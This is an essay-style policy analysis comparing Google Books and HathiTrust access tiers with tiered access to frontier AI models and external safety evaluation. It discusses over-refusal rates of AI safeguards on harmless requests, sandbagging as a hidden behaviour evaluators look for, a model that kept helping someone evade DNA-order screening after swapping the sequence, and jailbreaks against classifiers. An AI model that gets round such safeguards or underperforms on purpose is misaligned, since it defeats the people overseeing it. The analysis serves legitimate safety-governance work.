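Spending limits would work better on a weaker model. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI measured its progress against tokens used, up to 100 million. AISI later found that raising the limit on computing changes how difficult a task an agent can solve. A tight limit might therefore stop a model that can only just manage an attack.

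But the right limit would keep changing. According to OpenAI's system card, the security company Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. To give the same protection, the limit would have to be about two-thirds lower for Astra than for Sol, but honest customers would probably want to use the better model more.

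Google shows no text from dictionaries because even the smallest useful excerpt is too much. AI developers face the same difficulty. One successful break-in can be all an attacker wants, so a developer has to withhold the subject from everyone it hasn't vetted. But Google has to identify a dictionary only once, while an AI developer has to classify every request and will sometimes get it wrong.

Counting is more useful for flagging possible misuse. OpenAI may send an account for deeper review if it repeatedly tries to chain exploits or searches for flaws on a large scale. It can then restrict or ban the account, or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. At the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, OpenAI would have about five hours to notice and intervene.

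### One checkpoint under several settings

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show more precisely where the barrier is. Before releasing the model on November 17, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions that shared a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) but had different biological safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a test of whether an agent would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences.

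| Safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards (an unreleased "railfree" version) | 0% |

The underlying model was highly capable whatever the settings, and the safeguards determined whether users could access this ability. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the screening task. On a separate test of virology knowledge, the first version without classifiers scored about 61% on the questions it answered, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

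The 2.1% was a surprise because GPT-6 Astra had refused every request in the screening test with its classifiers off. In some cases, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. That reduced the immediate danger, but a user might have applied the same advice to the original sequence. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied the updated version.

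A tester with access only to the production versions would have missed this fault, because the system-level safeguards in those versions blocked every request. The fault would have mattered most in a programme that switches off classifiers for vetted biologists. OpenAI says its trusted-access programmes keep monitoring users and still block the most dangerous kinds of help. But if the model itself hardly ever refuses, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on those checks and the original vetting. SecureBio therefore recommends keeping both the model's own refusals and the classifiers, since an attacker might also get past the classifiers with a jailbreak.

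Google Books never sends a blocked strip to a reader's computer, whatever the reader types. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, can produce the dangerous answer for anyone, and withholding it depends on the model or a classifier judging the request correctly. A score of 100% on one test is good evidence that the safeguards work on requests of that kind, but someone could still find a wording that gets through.

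### Who assigns the tier

Copyright law and rights holders decide most books' tiers, and an outsider can at least check the publication date and ask the publisher. OpenAI and Anthropic decide much more themselves. They choose the restricted subjects, set the sensitivity of the classifiers and vet the applicants. There are good reasons for this, since a developer knows its model better than anyone else and can change a classifier within days. But it also sells the model, competes with some possible applicants and loses business when its safeguards annoy people. OpenAI's criteria leave it plenty of room for judgement, since two reasonable reviewers could easily disagree about how much an applicant would strengthen cybersecurity.

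The US government overruled Anthropic's choice in June 2026. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, three days after the launch, to force Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a jailbreak had prompted the controls. Both models returned on July 1, Fable with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

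In Google Books terms, the government moved both models to "no preview" for 19 days. It could do this only because both were hosted. The withdrawal also took Mythos away from the defenders Anthropic had already vetted, even though the reported problem was a way around safeguards that Mythos was never meant to have. A government that can assign tiers only by withdrawing whole models has much less precise control over access than the developer does.

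The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so, according to the Lawfare analysis. The analysis calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic had already said in its June announcement that it would expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government.

Public officials have a better claim than a company to decide who may use a tool that could damage a power grid. They can also consider all developers' models together. But their claim is strongest when they publish their rules and let people challenge decisions. Google and the Authors Guild had a public standard, copyright law, to argue about for ten years, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access in three days.

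### False alarms, favouritism and appeals

Critics can object that the safeguards obstruct the people they are supposed to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt long tasks and work that has no obvious connection to security.

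Biologists have the same problem. In an earlier SecureBio test, described in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

Anthropic replies that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, and that it chose overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, and telling users about the switch lets them look for help elsewhere. OpenAI replies that verified defenders can apply for fewer refusals. This is only a partial answer for Astra, because the reduction in refusals so far extends only to Red.

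Favouritism is a harder objection to dismiss. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) names 17 participants in Trusted Access for Cyber. Eight are large financial companies, such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and most of the others are well-known technology or security firms. These organizations have much to protect, and many people depend on them. But they can already afford good security teams, and early access gives them a further advantage over smaller rivals.

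OpenAI points to $10 million in credits for other defenders. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which help secure the software components that other programs rely on, so their discoveries can help people who will never join the programme. Individuals can also apply for Blue, and buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. These measures answer part of the complaint, but they don't help an independent researcher who needs Astra with fewer refusals, because individuals can't apply for Red. OpenAI mentions exceptions but offers no way to request one.

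An organization can at least supervise its employees and answer for what they do, which is a fair reason to treat it differently. A small research group could perhaps get similar treatment if a university or software foundation vouched for it. Google Books avoids the issue because its tiers don't depend on who the reader is, but that works only because showing someone an extra page of a novel carries almost no risk of disaster.

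People who lose access have few ways to challenge the decision. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user described losing access and then failing a new identity check. After turning on the required account security, the user got a message saying they weren't eligible for the check. Another user had the same problem and was still waiting for support to reply.

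OpenAI admitted that it had removed some people's access to Blue by mistake and apologized, but it asked them to apply again under the current rules. It did tell people whom to contact if the process failed, and a few forum posts can't show how common such problems are. Still, OpenAI could have restored people's access first and checked afterwards, rather than make them risk rejection because of its own error.

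A developer has some reason to be secretive about refusals, since a detailed explanation could help an attacker write a better application. But on appeal, a second reviewer could examine the evidence without showing all of it to the applicant, and OpenAI could commit to a deadline. Mistaken refusals matter more here than in Google Books, because a defender whom OpenAI turns away can't buy the same permissions elsewhere, while a reader who reaches the end of a preview can usually buy or borrow the book. A proper appeal would therefore be worth some extra effort.

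## Research access to closed collections and closed models

The four Google Books tiers set how much of a book a person may read, so they don't suit a linguist who wants to trace a word through a million novels. The linguist doesn't want to read the novels, but snippets aren't enough because a program has to process every page. Someone who tests an AI model for dangerous abilities similarly needs to examine the whole model, including versions and data that customers never see, but doesn't need to keep it.

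### The research corpus in the 2008 settlement

The settlement that Judge Chin rejected in 2011 would have let researchers run programs on the full text of books, while limiting preview readers to 20% of a book. Jonathan Band's guide for LLRX describes a "Research Corpus" of all the digital copies from the Library Project, which Google and up to two other centres would have hosted.

The research had to be "non-consumptive", meaning that a computer analyses the books and nobody reads substantial portions to understand their content. Studies of language change, automatic translation and search methods qualified. *Principles and Recommendations for the Google Book Search Settlement*, a blog post from November 2008, calls the term funny but supports the idea, because statistical studies don't interfere with an author's interest in selling books to human readers.

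Researchers would have needed an affiliation with a participating library, a university, a non-profit research organization or a government agency, or would have had to show a library that they had the skills and resources for the work. They would have filed a research agenda in advance for the host to check. They could have read passages when the study required it, or to explain and verify the results. They could have sold an algorithm developed on the corpus, but they couldn't have directly sold information extracted from the books. Outside auditors would have inspected the hosts regularly, and the rights holder of a book still on sale could have withdrawn it from the corpus.

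### Computing on books inside a capsule

HathiTrust, the digital library that Google's partner libraries built, created a working version of this idea. Its Research Center, at Indiana University and the University of Illinois, dates from 2011 and at first offered only books that were out of copyright. In September 2018, HathiTrust (2018) opened its complete collection of 16.7 million items to non-consumptive research. For copyrighted books, the only route was the Data Capsule, according to HathiTrust's *HTRC Transition FAQ*. A capsule was a virtual computer that ran on the Center's own systems. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Data Capsule Terms of Use* and its *HTRC Data Capsule Specifications and Usage Guide* describe how it worked:

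1. The researcher sent the Center a form stating the intended use and the kinds of output to expect.
2. In "maintenance mode", the researcher could use the internet and install any software, but couldn't open the books.
3. In "secure mode", the software could open the books, but the capsule restricted its network access.
4. The researcher asked the Center to release the results. Staff or a program reviewed them, and the Center could refuse.

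The HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) set the standard for the last step. Researchers could not export anything that contained enough of a book, "in quality or quantity", to substitute for its expressive content. They could export facts, which Judge Leval had also allowed, and short excerpts around a keyword, provided that nobody could combine the excerpts into a substantial part of the book.

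For each export, a reviewer answers the same question the Second Circuit considered about snippets. The policy gives examples of acceptable exports but no numerical threshold, so the Center could allow a historian an unusual quotation that a fixed rule would block. But reviewers can miss things. Exports had to be human-readable, which helps prevent someone from hiding a book in an encrypted file, but a determined researcher could perhaps still disguise a chapter as a long table of numbers. The policy also doesn't specify whether reviewers compared exports from different researchers, who could each have taken a different part of the same book.

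The HathiTrust Research Center ended its services on September 30, 2026, after HathiTrust decided to stop funding it because many member libraries rarely used it. In August, Authors Alliance (2026) announced a successor project, Transparent Books, with a five-year, $5 million grant from the Mellon Foundation. The project is meant to provide text-mining and other AI research services based on HathiTrust's collection of more than 19 million volumes. Those services are not yet available, so researchers have no replacement for the capsules. A research tier serves few people and earns little, which makes it easier to cut than a public search page.

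### Why word counts seem safe

The HathiTrust Research Center also published data that anyone could download without a capsule. For each page, the data listed how many times each word occurred, with the word's part of speech. An early trial release covered a quarter of a million volumes. The derived data is due to move to HathiTrust or another host, according to the Center's *2026 HTRC Transition Guide*.

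The counts show which words are on the page but not their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical counts. Ten different words can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and a full page has hundreds of words. The data the Center published is close to Leval's alphabetical book, one page at a time. It is a poor substitute for reading but useful to someone studying vocabulary or the rise of a genre.

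The number of possible word orders exaggerates the protection, though, because nearly all of them are gibberish that a program trained on English can rule out. Such a program could probably rebuild a chapter heading or a very short page. On a full page, it would be more likely to produce fluent sentences that mix up who did what to whom.

Counts might reveal more if combined with a language model that has memorized part of the book. They would help someone without the book distinguish the author's text from text the model made up, since a made-up page is very unlikely to contain exactly the right words.

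The policy requires only that, "to the best of the HTRC's knowledge", nobody can easily process the released data to reconstruct a substantial portion of a book. It doesn't cite a test in which anyone tried to do this. It also dates from 2017, two years before GPT-2, so it would be worth attempting a reconstruction with a current model before anyone relies on the same reasoning for new releases.

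Publishing longer sequences of words would be much riskier. If the Center released every five-word sequence on a page, a reader could take one, find another that begins with its last four words, and continue to the bottom of the page. Google fixed the position of its snippets to prevent this sort of chaining. Single words don't overlap, so they can't be chained this way. The policy allows some word sequences to leave a capsule, but its examples are only two words long.

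### When researchers take copies home

In March, HathiTrust (2026) disclosed that Anna's Archive, a pirate website, had 8.5 million items from its collection. The largest set contained only public-domain books and may have come from the service through which HathiTrust sends datasets to researchers, though HathiTrust doesn't know how the pirates got it from there. Another set appeared after an attack on HathiTrust's systems in June 2025, and the smallest may have come from automated downloading. HathiTrust doesn't mention the capsules in its statement, which is only weak evidence that they weren't breached. But the disclosure does show that the library faced determined thieves, who were offering money for more.

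Meta had a similar experience after it gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, weights included, in February 2023. The full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. Vetting recipients is a poor safeguard when each has a complete copy, since a single leak is enough to make the model public.

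### What an evaluator needs to see

External evaluators test closed models for dangerous abilities, often shortly before release. They can't tell from ordinary queries why a model won't explain how to make a toxin. The model may lack the knowledge, its training may make it refuse, or a classifier may have blocked the answer. SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only because OpenAI supplied versions with the classifiers off.

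Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) review the benefits and risks of deeper access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions without safeguards | Whether the model can do something it normally refuses | A tool that a dishonest evaluator could use in an attack |
| Log-probabilities | How likely an answer is, even a rare one | Clues to the model's size and design |
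| Fine-tuning | Abilities that come out after a little retraining | Datasets and methods for getting around safeguards, if they leak |
| Internal states and training signals | Signs of hidden behaviour, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test | Information that could help someone reconstruct parts of the model |

Log-probabilities show why evaluators ask for more than text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only text needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the answer's probability from a single response.

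The developer can provide this access without handing over the weights file, either by letting evaluators inspect internal states through a special API or by inviting them to work on site. This is the same capsule arrangement used for books, and it seems to suit models about as well. But the technology isn't fully ready. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient at large computations, and secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

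### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term in detail. To make it more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions without safeguards; the model's full reasoning | Topics in the training data; system prompt; how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 working days |
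| AL2 | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; classifier responses | The developer's own test methods; settings for tools | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Internal states and training signals; direct access to the classifiers | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They read the European code as requiring at least AL1, but acknowledge that others may read it differently.

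By January 2026, developers had at various times provided several parts of AL2, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had shown British and American government testers details of their classifiers. No developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. Outside evaluators had not yet worked with full access to a closed model's internals. Charnock and colleagues used public information, so some evaluators may have had more access under confidential agreements.

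The most striking gap is in time. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, at most a quarter of what even AL1 calls for. Security is a much better reason to guard a model's internal states than to set a short deadline, because an honest evaluator with three more weeks of the same access learns few more trade secrets. A longer evaluation does take more staff time and delay the release, and the model may change while the evaluators are still testing it. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". That seems right for the technical access, but reaching AL2 also depends on companies accepting the delay.

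### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues' framework, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, covers only closed models and starts from the developer's concerns. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and the views of 39 experts, some from frontier AI companies.

The framework has seven categories of risk: model theft, reproducing a model's abilities using knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering with the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. Real-world misuse is listed separately as a possible outcome. The summary lists six kinds of access, but the rating table splits them into eight. These are some of the main ratings.

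| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Tampering | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

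A rating measures how much a kind of access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much harm it would do. Nearly every jailbreak works through queries, while reading a model's internals only makes one easier to design, so queries get the higher rating for jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues judge permission to change a model's internals to be the riskiest access overall, and queries and evaluation results the least risky. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them, which is sensible because developers disclose few incidents and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

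Google supported the project and has an interest in the outcome because outsiders evaluate its models too. The table has no column for the risk of giving evaluators too little access, which is that they miss a dangerous ability and the developer releases the model. A company could therefore use the ratings to justify refusing access without weighing that risk. But the accompanying text argues at length that restricted access weakens evaluations, so the omission looks more like a limit of the method than a favour to Google.

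HathiTrust's researchers would have recognized many of the recommended controls. Evaluators would work in environments that don't allow exports, with sessions logged by the developer and credentials that expire automatically. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to report dangerous discoveries to the developer within a set number of hours.

### What the evaluator remembers

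A text miner takes a table of results out of a capsule, and a reviewer can check the table for any of the author's prose. An evaluator may leave with a score and also remember how to get a model to do something dangerous, and no reviewer can inspect or delete that memory.

Text miners also remember what they see, but very few people could memorize a novel, whereas a method for getting past a safeguard may fit in one sentence. The dictionary problem applies here too, because the smallest useful piece is short enough to remember. Charnock and colleagues raise a related commercial concern, that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently pass on what they have learned about one company's systems to another. A non-disclosure agreement discourages people from sharing what they learned, but they still remember it.

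Knowledge of a flaw loses value when the developer fixes it, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. But a method that no longer works on one hosted model might still work on a competitor's, or on weights that people have already downloaded. Evaluators also have much of their skill before they get access, so keeping a jailbreak expert away from a new model doesn't remove that skill, and it makes the developer less likely to hear about a flaw before criminals find it.

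Another difference is that HathiTrust had no stake in what scholars' results showed about the books, while an AI developer that checks an evaluator's report before publication has a great deal at stake and could cite security to suppress an embarrassing result. Charnock and colleagues suggest that when developers share their internal test reports with evaluators, they could redact sensitive information that isn't central to the results. The same rule might work for evaluators' reports, so that a developer could remove the method but not the score. Someone independent would still have to settle the hard cases, because readers sometimes need to see the method to judge whether the score is right.
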